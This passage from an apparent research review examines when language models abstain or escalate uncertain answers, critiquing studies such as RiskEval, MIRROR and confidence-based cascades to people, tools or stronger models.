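The study also provides better evidence from steering. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstention, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low output probability. Even without the component they shared, each vector changed how often the model abstained. A simple preference for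 the option to abstain cannot explain the effect, because neither vector came from a prompt that offered it. The test used only 200 questions and one model. Steering towards low confidence had the clearer effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions, which left little room for a decrease.

These findings are consistent with models almost never abstaining in RiskEval. A model may get a high AUROC because the questions it declines are the ones it is least confident about, and still decline far too few.

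### Following a threshold or working one out

Models abstained more as the threshold rose in the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study, but in RiskEval they hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed. This may be because models can follow a threshold they are given but fail to work one out from a penalty. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt gave the threshold, while RiskEval left the model to calculate it.

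In the gambling experiment by Wu and colleagues, models weighed gains and losses much better when they had no question to answer, which supports part of this account. In one sampled reply, a model put its confidence at 95%, with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one. It argued that the potential loss outweighed the gain, but answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average. Models may therefore be able to do the calculation but skip it.

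Moon's training experiment offers a more direct comparison. After training on explicit thresholds, OLMo 3 7B answered far fewer questions at a threshold of 0.75 than at 0.5. When the prompt instead gave penalties equivalent to thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew. What it had learned about thresholds did not carry over to the same rule expressed in points. But asking for a short reply also undid the training's effect, so the change of wording may have mattered more than the model's failure to calculate the threshold from the penalty.

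Moon's other results count against the reconciliation as a general explanation. The small models did not follow even an explicit threshold. A larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, did not either, and abstained on 66% of questions whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.9. The ability to follow a threshold seems to depend on the model and, as the search for a Gemma prompt showed, on the wording of the prompt.

Training on thresholds has not reliably produced this ability either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. They gave it a threshold t and a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer was 5.7 times the reward for a right one. None of the four versions of the training they compared gave a consistent gain at two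 thresholds not used in training. Each run lasted only 252 updates, so longer training might do better.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to thresholds. RiskEval's prompt asked for a best answer, while Kumaran and colleagues presented abstention as a request for advice. In the second phase of their study, GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions even though the prompt included neither a threshold nor a penalty. Much of the difference in abstention could therefore come from how the prompts presented the option.

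A decisive test would keep the models, questions and option to abstain the same, and change only how the prompt states the rule. One version would give a threshold, such as 0.50, 0.75 or 0.91. A second would give only the equivalent penalty of 1, 3 or 10 points. A third would include the threshold that the model had worked out from the penalty in a separate call. The competing explanations predict different changes in abstention as the rule becomes stricter.

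| Explanation | Threshold given | Penalty given | Threshold worked out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do not turn penalties into thresholds while answering | Rises | Flat | Rises |
| Models do not apply stated rules to their own answers | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| RiskEval's prompt discouraged abstention | Rises | Rises | Rises |

If the abstention rate did not change in the third version, the researchers would need to check whether the model had calculated the right threshold, since a wrong one could produce the same result. They would also need to test several paraphrases of each version, so that the result did not depend on one wording, and to compare each model's accuracy on the questions it answered with its accuracy on those it declined, because abstaining at random could also produce the predicted rise.

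## Sending a model's weak domains to an outside resolver

When a developer cannot rely on a model to decline work it would get wrong, they can use a routing rule to escalate some of the work to a resolver, which may be a person, a tool or another model. In Experiment 9 of MIRROR, Wang used each model's measured accuracy to identify its weaker domains, and a rule then escalated the work in them. Wang reports that this cut confident failures by 76%, while showing models their own scores had no effect. The rule reduces errors mainly because it sends about half of the work elsewhere. Escalating the same amount at random would have achieved most of the reduction.

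### When escalation pays

Let p be the model's chance of being right on a task, q the resolver's chance, and c the cost of using the resolver, as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. Escalation pays when

q − c > p

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule minimizes the combined cost of errors and escalations. For example, if a reviewer is right 90% of the time and a review costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth, the model should keep any task it has at least an 80% chance of getting right.

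The rule changes if a wrong answer costs L points, as in the earlier scoring scheme. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L, and escalating is worth q − (1 − q)L − c, so escalation pays when

q − p > c / (1 + L)

With a cost of 0.5, the resolver must be 25 percentage points more accurate than the model if L is 1, but only about 5 points if L is 10.

Many routers use only the model's chance of being right. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is enough if the resolver is equally good at every task, but it can fail if the resolver is a specialist. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of getting a legal question right and a 60% chance on a calculation, while the resolver has a 30% chance on the legal question and a 100% chance on the calculation. A router that escalates the task the model is less likely to get right will send the legal question, where the resolver is less accurate than the model,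 and keep the calculation.

The hardest tasks may also be the wrong ones to escalate. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines when to pass questions from a small model to a large one. Both models tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on very hard ones, so escalation helps most on those in between. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, both models often lacked the necessary knowledge, and the researchers stopped testing escalation signals on it.

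To raise accuracy, a resolver has to be more accurate than the model on the tasks it receives, however accurate it is overall. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) illustrate this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* with a conventional classifier that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. Their policy sent 44% of days to a simulated reviewer, including many on which even a small risk of error mattered a lot. The classifier was already right on about 93% of those 44% of days. A reviewer with 90% accuracy therefore lowered overall accuracy from the classifier's 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

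*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can also be a useful resolver. The small model was right on 92.7% of test questions, and Gemma 4 31B on 87.5%. Sending Gemma the 10% of answers the small model was least confident in raised accuracy to 93.4%. Sending it the least confident half lowered accuracy to 87.7%, while sending a random half would have given about 90.1%. Gemma was better than the small model on the most doubtful answers but much worse on the moderately doubtful ones.

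Another problem with using a second model to confirm an answer is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the overlap was greater for more accurate models. A developer can only learn how many errors a second model would correct by testing it on the tasks the rule would escalate.

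### Four conditions

Experiment 9 has 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. All 16 models received the same 297 tasks, and Wang matched the other 300 to each model's strengths and weaknesses. In the settings with tools, a model could answer each part itself, use a tool or defer. A domain counted as weak if the model's accuracy on ordinary questions there was below the model's median across the eight domains, so about half of each model's domains count as weak, however good the model is.

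Wang measured the confident failure rate (CFR), the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempts and gets wrong, under four conditions.

| Condition | Who decides, and with what information | CFR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, with no added information | 0.600 |
| 2 | The model, with its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| 3 | The model, with its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
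| 4 | An outside rule based on the scores | 0.143 |

Seeing the scores made no detectable difference (p = 0.90). Adding the instruction lowered the rate by 9 percentage points (p = 0.0004). Wang's abstract concludes that "only architectural constraint is effective", which is too strong because the model still made every decision in the third condition.

Models could probably read the scores they ignored. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models their measured accuracy in various exam subjects, and all of them repeated the figures exactly. But a model cannot decide whether to escalate from a score of 40% alone. It also needs to know how good the resolver is and how much it costs, and the second condition added only the scores.

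Domain scores may also be a poor guide to the next task. In another test, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on four questions per subject and used it to predict accuracy on the next four. Separate scores for each subject predicted better than one overall average in only two of six setups. Four questions give a very noisy score. MIRROR uses many more, but its scores come from single questions rather than two-part tasks.

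Other evidence shows that models can learn to use such information. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. For each case, the model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The researchers judged these choices assuming that a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, so the model should escalate when the stated accuracy is below 75%.

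| Prompt | Correct choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy and cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, with more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy and cost, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of prediction absent from its training data. The experiment gave the model an accuracy figure to apply, so it doesn't test whether the model knows its own accuracy, and the reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition. The result is still strong evidence that escalation can be improved without an outside rule.

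### What the confident failure rate leaves out

The fall to 0.143 in the fourth condition partly follows from how the CFR is defined. The CFR counts an error only if the model attempts a part in a weak domain, which the rule forbids. Perfect enforcement would bring the CFR to zero even if Wang had chosen the weak domains at random, or if the resolver got every escalated part wrong. In a separate comparison of routers, the domain rule's CFR is zero.

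The CFR also doesn't count errors in a model's stronger domains. Wang's figures for the whole system, averaged over 11 models, allow these errors to be counted. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

| Condition | Escalated | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly | Accuracy on parts the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no added information | 10.2% | 32.4% | 57.4% | 36% |
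| 2: own scores | 15.3% | 31.0% | 53.7% | 37% |
| 3: scores and instruction | 23.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 38% |
| 4: outside rule | 54.3% | 21.0% | 24.7% | 46% |

The models' wrong answers fell from 57.4% of all parts to 24.7%, a reduction of 57%. This reduction does not depend on which domains count as weak. But under the outside rule, more than half of the answers the models gave were still wrong.

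### Escalating the same share at random

Any rule that sends more work to a better resolver will raise the success rate, so researchers can test whether a rule sends the right work by comparing it with one that escalates the same share at random. Pishehvar and colleagues made this comparison at matched cost. On school mathematics problems, a signal based on disagreement between a model's repeated answers beat random escalation by up to nine percentage points.

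Wang does not report this comparison for the main result, but the published figures allow an estimate. If the resolver is always right, the system succeeds on every part that is escalated or that the model answers correctly, so success would rise from 42.6% at baseline (10.2% + 32.4%) to 75.3% under the outside rule (54.3% + 21.0%).

Now suppose a random rule starts from the baseline and escalates more parts until it also reaches 54.3%. The model keeps 45.7% of the parts and is right on them as often as at baseline, so success is

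54.3% + 45.7% × (32.4 / 89.8) = 54.3% + 16.5% = 70.8%

Of the 32.7-point gain, about 28.2 points come from escalating more work and 4.5 from choosing that work by domain. With the same amount of additional escalation, a perfect rule, which would escalate only parts the model was going to get wrong, would reach 42.6% + 44.1% = 86.7%. The domain rule therefore achieves a little over a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

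This estimate assumes that a model is equally likely to get a given part right in every condition. It also treats the 11 models' averages as if they described one model. Wang tested the models in three settings, and the setting without tools had no fourth condition, so the averages may not cover the same attempts. Without results for individual models, there is no way to say how much of the 4.5 points could be chance.

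Judging by the same figures, the models in the third condition seem to have picked out difficult parts about as well as the outside rule did, but they escalated far fewer of them. Compared with the baseline, the models escalated an additional 13.3% of the parts and gave 3.6 points fewer correct answers, so they would have got about 27% of those extra parts right had they answered them (3.6 / 13.3). For the rule, the figure is 26% (11.4 / 44.1). Both are well below the 36% accuracy at baseline. Whether the models escalated too few parts depends on the cost of the resolver.

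Another published figure suggests that choosing by domain did not help. Wang reports that the models would have failed on 61.3% of the escalated work, which Wang counts as 1.6 failures prevented per unnecessary escalation. But in Wang's analysis of imperfect resolvers, models that attempt everything fail on about 63% of all parts. Choosing parts at random would therefore have caught failures at about the same rate. This conflicts with the 74% failure rate implied by the calculation above, and the figures probably come from different sets of results. The benefit of choosing by domain could be anywhere from nothing to a few points.

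Commercial routers also gain little from sorting work by subject. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six routers in 14 settings, using questions from 17 benchmarks. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. Many routers sent most questions from a given source to one model, regardless of difficulty. Even a router designed to send questions from each source to the best model for that source did no better than random choice when the researchers charged a fixed cost for each use of a model.

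MIRROR's rule has the same limitation, because it escalates tasks in a weak domain whether they are easy or hard. The commercial routers, however, are designed mainly to save money, and the choice of models left little room for improvement. Even the researchers' own router, which sent harder questions to the stronger model, did not beat random choice.

### Resolvers that make mistakes

Wang also measured resolvers' accuracy on a separate set of tasks designed to resemble real work. On 540 escalated parts, human resolvers were right 49.1% of the time and tools 52.0%, for 50.2% overall. The 75.3% success rate is therefore an upper bound.

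To estimate success with imperfect resolvers, Wang used a baseline in which the model attempts everything and is right on 37.3% of parts. The outside rule escalates 49.9% of them. The model then answers 22.4% of all parts correctly, and the resolver adds its own correct answers:

success with the domain rule = 22.4% + 49.9% × q

If a random rule escalates the same share, the model is right on 37.3% of the 50.1% it keeps, which is 18.7% of all parts:

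success with a random rule = 18.7% + 49.9% × q

| Resolver's accuracy (q) | No escalation | Random rule | Domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 57.3% |
| 80% | 37.3% | 58.6% | 62.3% |
| 100% | 37.3% | 68.5% | 72.3% |

The domain rule's advantage over random choice is just under four points in every row because the calculation assumes that the resolver is equally good at every part. If the resolver is weak in the same domains as the model, the domain rule sends it the questions it is worst at, and the advantage shrinks or disappears. This overlap is likely when the resolver is another language model, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

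The escalation formula also shows that escalating only the weak domains is not always the best policy. The figures imply that the model would be right on about 30% of the parts the rule escalates and is right on 45% of those it keeps. A resolver that is right half the time is more accurate on both, so escalating everything would give 50% success, compared with 47.5% under the domain rule.

Whether to keep any work with the model therefore depends on the resolver's cost. If the resolver is right half the time, the domain rule beats both escalating everything and escalating nothing only when an escalation costs between about 5% and 20% of the value of a right answer. Below that range it is better to escalate everything, and above it to escalate nothing. With a perfect resolver, the range is 55% to 70%.

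A median split doesn't account for this. A model that was at least 95% accurate in every domain would still escalate about half of its work, even to a resolver that was right only half the time. A developer should instead set an absolute threshold for each domain, based on the resolver's accuracy there and its cost.

### The confidence-based routers

Wang compared the domain rule with four routers that use signs of the model's confidence. The first escalates the parts with the lowest confidence, the second uses an approximate measure of how consistent the model's answers are, and the third uses recalibrated confidence. These three escalate the same share as the domain rule. The fourth sets its cut-off to meet a target error rate, so it has to escalate far more.

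Random escalation is again the baseline. A rule that escalates 48% of the parts at random should remove about 48% of the confident failures in weak domains, so a router chooses better than chance only if it reduces the CFR by a larger percentage than the share of parts it escalates.

| Router | Escalated, no-tool setting | Fall in CFR | Escalated, all settings | Fall in CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
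| Weak domains | 48.6% | 100% | 48.4% | 100% |
| Low confidence | 48.6% | 56.0% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| Low consistency | 48.6% | 56.1% | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Target error rate | 85.3% | 87.1% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Several of the confidence-based routers do about as well as chance. Recalibrated confidence matches chance exactly in the no-tool setting, and the target-error router does so in all settings. The clearest improvements are in the no-tool setting, where the low-confidence and low-consistency routers beat chance by about 7.5 points. In a further comparison that added results from the second condition, the three routers with matched shares beat chance by two to four points.

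The 100% fall for the domain rule again follows from the definition of the CFR, so it does not show that the rule chooses better than the others. The CFR also puts the confidence-based routers at a disadvantage, because they can escalate likely errors in any domain but it counts only those in weak domains. A router that caught every error in a model's stronger domains and none in its weaker ones would show no benefit on this measure.

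A fairer test would count all the errors each router prevents, with the same resolver and the same share escalated. Wang does not report this. The comparison shows that these particular confidence signals were poor at finding failures in weak domains, but without that count it does not show that domain scores are a better basis for routing than confidence.

### How firm the numbers are

The size of the reduction varies from one part of Wang's paper to another.

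| Analysis | CFR at baseline | CFR with outside rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.600 | 0.143 | 76% |
| Estimate per 1,000 tasks | 0.562 | 0.214 | 62% |
| Weak means accuracy below 40% | 0.530 | 0.206 | 61% |
| Weak means below the model's median | 0.516 | 0.242 | 53% |

The last row uses the definition that Wang calls primary, yet it gives the smallest reduction. Wang presents the range of 53% to 61% as evidence that the result holds under different definitions. That range supports a fall of at least half in this measure, but not the 76% in the abstract.

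Missing data also make the size of the reduction uncertain. One analysis found that failed calls to the models left 28% of the task parts without a result, although according to the dataset's description such failures affect only 3% to 4% of records. Wang found that the gaps were probably not random. Counting missing results as wrong answers lowers the reduction to about 56%. Under another assumption about how the missing results differ from the rest, the reduction could be anywhere from 12% to 78%.

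Some of the baseline rates are also hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3's CFR of 1 means it attempted every part in its weak domains and got all of them wrong, although it answered 39% of MIRROR's ordinary questions correctly. Mistral Large's rate was 0.907 in the main experiment but 0.260 when Wang repeated part of it with more randomness in the model's choice of words. Wang suggests that the randomness sometimes produced a right answer by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, but the repeat used only 100 tasks. Another model flagged 54 of the 297 shared tasks as possibly faulty, so some apparent failures may come from the tasks themselves.

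The outside rule escalates 54% of the work in the main system-level results, but Wang estimates that it raises total cost by only 0.28% and the average time per task from 10.26 to 10.44 seconds. With about half of the parts escalated, the added time is roughly 0.4 seconds per escalated part. A person could not read and answer a task in that time, so the estimate can't describe a system that relies on human reviewers. A developer would have to measure the cost of review directly, because the escalation formula depends on it.

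Wang also tested 20 people, whose average CFR was zero, compared with 0.387 for the best model. But they answered nearly all of the ordinary questions correctly, so they had no clear weak domains. Wang used each person's two lowest-scoring domains instead. People who can answer almost everything will make few confident errors whether or not they know their limits. Harder tasks would show whether people hand over work they would get wrong. The result is also weak evidence about human reviewers, who were right on only 49.1% of the escalated parts in Wang's more realistic tasks.

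## Outside rules that use the model's own confidence

Instead of routing whole domains, a system can route each item separately. The model reports its confidence in each answer, and a fixed rule outside the model uses that confidence to accept the answer or send the item elsewhere.

Models that decide for themselves when to escalate use very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that all eight of their models escalated less as their accuracy rose, but models with the same accuracy could escalate at vastly different rates. With an outside rule, the developer can set the threshold according to how serious a mistake would be. Most trials of such rules report fewer errors. The size of the reduction depends on how reliably the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and on what the resolver does with the escalated work.

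### Errors against the share of work kept

According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Chow proposed the cost-based version of this idea in 1970, long before language models. A classifier may reject a case instead of labelling it, to minimise the expected loss. As with the answering rule, the costs determine how sure the classifier must be to label a case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses are wrong.

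Often nobody can put a price on a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore start from an acceptable error rate. They call the share of cases a classifier keeps its coverage, and the error rate on those cases its selective risk:

selective risk = share of all cases kept and wrong / share of all cases kept

Their method takes a trained classifier and a confidence score, and uses a graded sample to search for a threshold that meets the target while keeping as many cases as possible. A statistical bound allows for luck in the sample. In their experiments, the true error rate had at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the bound. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for a classifier that was 93.5% accurate overall. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the error rate among the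 images that each row rejects but the row above keeps.

| Images kept | Error rate on images kept | Error rate on newly rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 5.7% | – |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 50% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 40% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 34% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% | 9% |

Each further cut in errors requires rejecting more correctly labelled images for every error caught. At first, about half of the newly rejected images are errors, but by the last step only about one in ten are. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the graded sample, so it would not cover a new domain.

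Unlike selective classification, "learning to defer" takes into account who receives a rejected case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compared the two and found that models that learned to defer were more accurate at each deferral rate. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a particular expert should handle each case. Most rules for language models use only a confidence threshold.

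### RiskEval with the decision taken away from the model

Models hardly ever abstained in RiskEval. Wang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if an outside rule had accepted an answer only when the model's stated confidence reached L/(1 + L), the threshold for a penalty of L. They report normalised utility, which is the average score divided by 1 + L. For a model that answers everything with accuracy a, this is

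(a − (1 − a)L) / (1 + L) = a − L / (1 + L)

or accuracy minus the threshold. If the rule accepts only a share s of the answers, and these have accuracy a, the result is s times that difference.

The table gives averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above. The last column follows from policy consistency, because the rule changes exactly the decisions that did not match the model's stated confidence.

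| Model | Own decisions | Outside rule | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | −0.610 | −0.033 | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 | 73% |
| Gemma 3n | −0.862 | −0.295 | 63% |
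| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | −0.790 | −0.369 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 38% |

The rule raised every model's score, but all of them stayed below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest because its stated confidence was so low that the rule blocked nearly all its answers. Its score therefore reflects declining to answer more than choosing the right questions to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more confident, and many of its wrong answers passed the threshold.

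A negative score under the rule means the accepted answers were right less often than the threshold required. The rule therefore corrects a model's failure to act on its confidence but does not correct errors in the confidence itself. It removed 99% of GPT-5-nano's loss and 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Recalibrating the stated confidence before applying the rule might have removed more of the loss, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

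Models could also gain little by answering, since at a penalty of 10 even a model that got every question right would score only 0.09 on this scale. On GPQA Diamond at the same high penalties, the rule raised three models' scores slightly above zero, to at most 0.007. On GSM8K, where most answers were right, it made little difference for most models, but it lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 0.005 to 0.002 because the model was underconfident there.

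### Passing doubtful items to a stronger model

When a model's confidence is low, a rule can often do better by passing the item to a stronger model than by withholding the answer. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the education organisation Khan Academy on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation of a mathematics problem met a marking criterion. Three experts had judged each one. A small model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and if the confidence was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company replaced the verdict. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

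| Small model | AUROC of its confidence | Kappa, small model | Kappa, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.810 |

The best combination had a kappa of 0.802, close to the 0.819 of Claude Opus 4.6 alone, at 76% lower cost and with 61% less delay. The Gemini pair did not close the gap at any threshold, because the small model used only three confidence values and nearly always reported near-certainty.

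The saving allows a rough comparison with random escalation. If escalated decisions cost about as much as others, at most 24% of all decisions can have gone to Opus. Escalating that many at random would have closed about a quarter of the gap between the two Claude models, while the confidence rule closed about half. However, the gap is small, and each kappa has a 95% interval of about ±0.03.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, ran a broader test with eight models and five benchmarks, using confidence scores based mostly on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Combining two models raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons.

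Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a confidence score adds over random escalation. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all possible escalation rates, is

gain = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for predicting whether its own answer is right, and A₂ is the AUROC of that confidence for predicting whether the second model's answer is right. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, the second 80%, and A₁ is 0.80. If the first model's confidence doesn't predict whether the second is right (A₂ = 0.5), the average gain is 7.2 percentage points. If A₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to 3.2 points, because the second model also gets many of the first model's low-confidence questions wrong.

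Knowing which questions are hard for every model is less useful for escalation than for abstention. In Bouchard's simulations, a third model improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks when confidence had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness. The improvement disappeared when confidence also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, even with the same AUROC.

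Passing uncertain items to another model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Evaluating fine-tuned, embedding-based, and zero-shot models for aspect-based sentiment analysis* describes a specialised classifier for news articles that passed its least confident items to a language model. In Slovenian, it passed on 10% of items (774), of which the language model corrected 45 and made 16 worse. In Serbo-Croatian, a different classifier passed on 30% of items (3,723), and the language model made 234 corrections and 190 new errors. The net gain per 100 items passed on was 3.7 in Slovenian and 1.2 in Serbo-Croatian.

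*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) separates finding doubtful items from fixing them by applying different remedies to the same least confident 10%. One remedy, averaging probabilities, improved results on most test sets but worsened them on SentiCoref. The classifier's performance on the items it kept hardly predicted the gain from escalating the rest (median correlation 0.05). A curve of errors against coverage describes only the items the model keeps, not how well the resolver handles the others.

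Escalating more items to a second model can lower accuracy. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), accuracy on three types of hallucination peaked when the first model escalated 20% to 30% of items, and on another type, escalating any items at all lowered accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) guards against a bad confidence threshold by running both models on a small graded sample of the actual work. It then picks the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy requirement, and escalates everything if none does.

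*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that when a mistake costs more than about 10 cents, giving every question to the large model generally works better than trying a small one first. The exception was a combination that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did poorly on its own but was unusually good at checking its answers.

### Passing doubtful items to people

Reviewers can check only some answers, so an escalation rule should send them the ones most likely to be wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured how well confidence identifies these answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding problems. The fifth of answers with the lowest stated confidence contained 45% of all errors, compared with 20% expected from a random fifth. The paper's own method of estimating confidence raised this to 50%, which would still leave half of the errors unreviewed.

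High accuracy can require people to review most of a model's responses. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a separate estimator to predict whether a model's responses were correct. People would still have had to review 79% of the responses to bring the whole system to 95% accuracy.

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compares using confidence to choose which predictions people review with choosing them at random. In its simulation of 1,000 predictions, people reviewed 235 and corrected 80% of the errors they saw.

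| Cases sent for review | Errors remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 222 |
| 235 at random | 180 |
| The 235 least confident | 156 |

Confidence therefore accounts for 24 of the 66 errors removed, or a little over a third, and the rest comes from reviewing that many cases regardless of confidence. The estimate for MIRROR's domain rule was about a seventh. The simulation assumes that reviewers never change a correct prediction into an error. If they did so for 10% of the correct predictions they saw, 172 errors would remain instead of 156.

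In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, an agent kept only the cases where its diagnosis was highly consistent and left the rest to clinicians. It kept 49.4% of cases, with 98.9% accuracy. Filtering by the model's own probability for the diagnosis worked less well, keeping 22.5% of cases with 97.6% accuracy at a threshold of 0.98. These accuracy figures cover only the cases the agent kept. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases, so an evaluation has to include the results of human review.

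Some models' confidence is almost useless to an outside rule. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence of 10 out of 10, so no threshold can separate right from wrong among those answers.

### Trying again when confidence is low

A rule can also send a doubtful question back to the same model. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a "metacognitive harness", a program around the model that uses its confidence to decide whether to try again. Across nine models, they had found that accuracy generally rose with confidence but that models did not reliably spend more reasoning on the questions they doubted. The harness makes that decision for them:

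1. Before solving the problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it feels it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem and then rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier combines the two ratings and either accepts the answer or asks for another attempt, up to four in all.
4. For each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, their confidence ratings and the reasons for those ratings, with an instruction to try a different method. It does not see the earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
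5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model picks one. It sees the reasoning and answers but not the confidence ratings.

Cao and colleagues fitted each model's classifier on 100 problems outside the test sets. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning, and compared the harness with other ways of using more computation.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
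|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Longer reasoning in one attempt | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a reward model picks | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a language model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than making four attempts at every question, and cost a little over half as much. The costs are only a rough guide, because on the science questions the critique method averaged 1.7 attempts for $0.41, while a single attempt cost $0.50. The comparison also changes several things at once, since the harness chooses which questions to retry, gives the model feedback on earlier attempts, and selects the final answer differently.

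To separate these effects, Cao and colleagues tested the harness on 100 questions with parts removed or replaced. The last column shows how often a first answer was right when the harness accepted it without a retry.

| Version | Accuracy | Attempts | Accepted first answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.00 | – |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 | 76.7% |
| Random retries, same number of attempts | 45.7% | 2.58 | 42.6% |
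| Only the rating after solving | 45.0% | 2.83 | 65.8% |
| Only the rating before solving | 42.0% | 3.06 | 67.7% |
| Hand-written rule instead of the classifier | 42.0% | 2.40 | 60.8% |
| Model sees its full earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 3.09 | 68.9% |

At face value, 1.7 points of the three-point gain came from making more attempts and 1.3 from using confidence to decide where to make them. But this test is too small to support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the gain does not come simply from more attempts. A difference of 1.3 points is about one question, and the interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%. The harness also gained much less on these questions than on the full test, where it gained 8.6 points. Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would give a much clearer answer.

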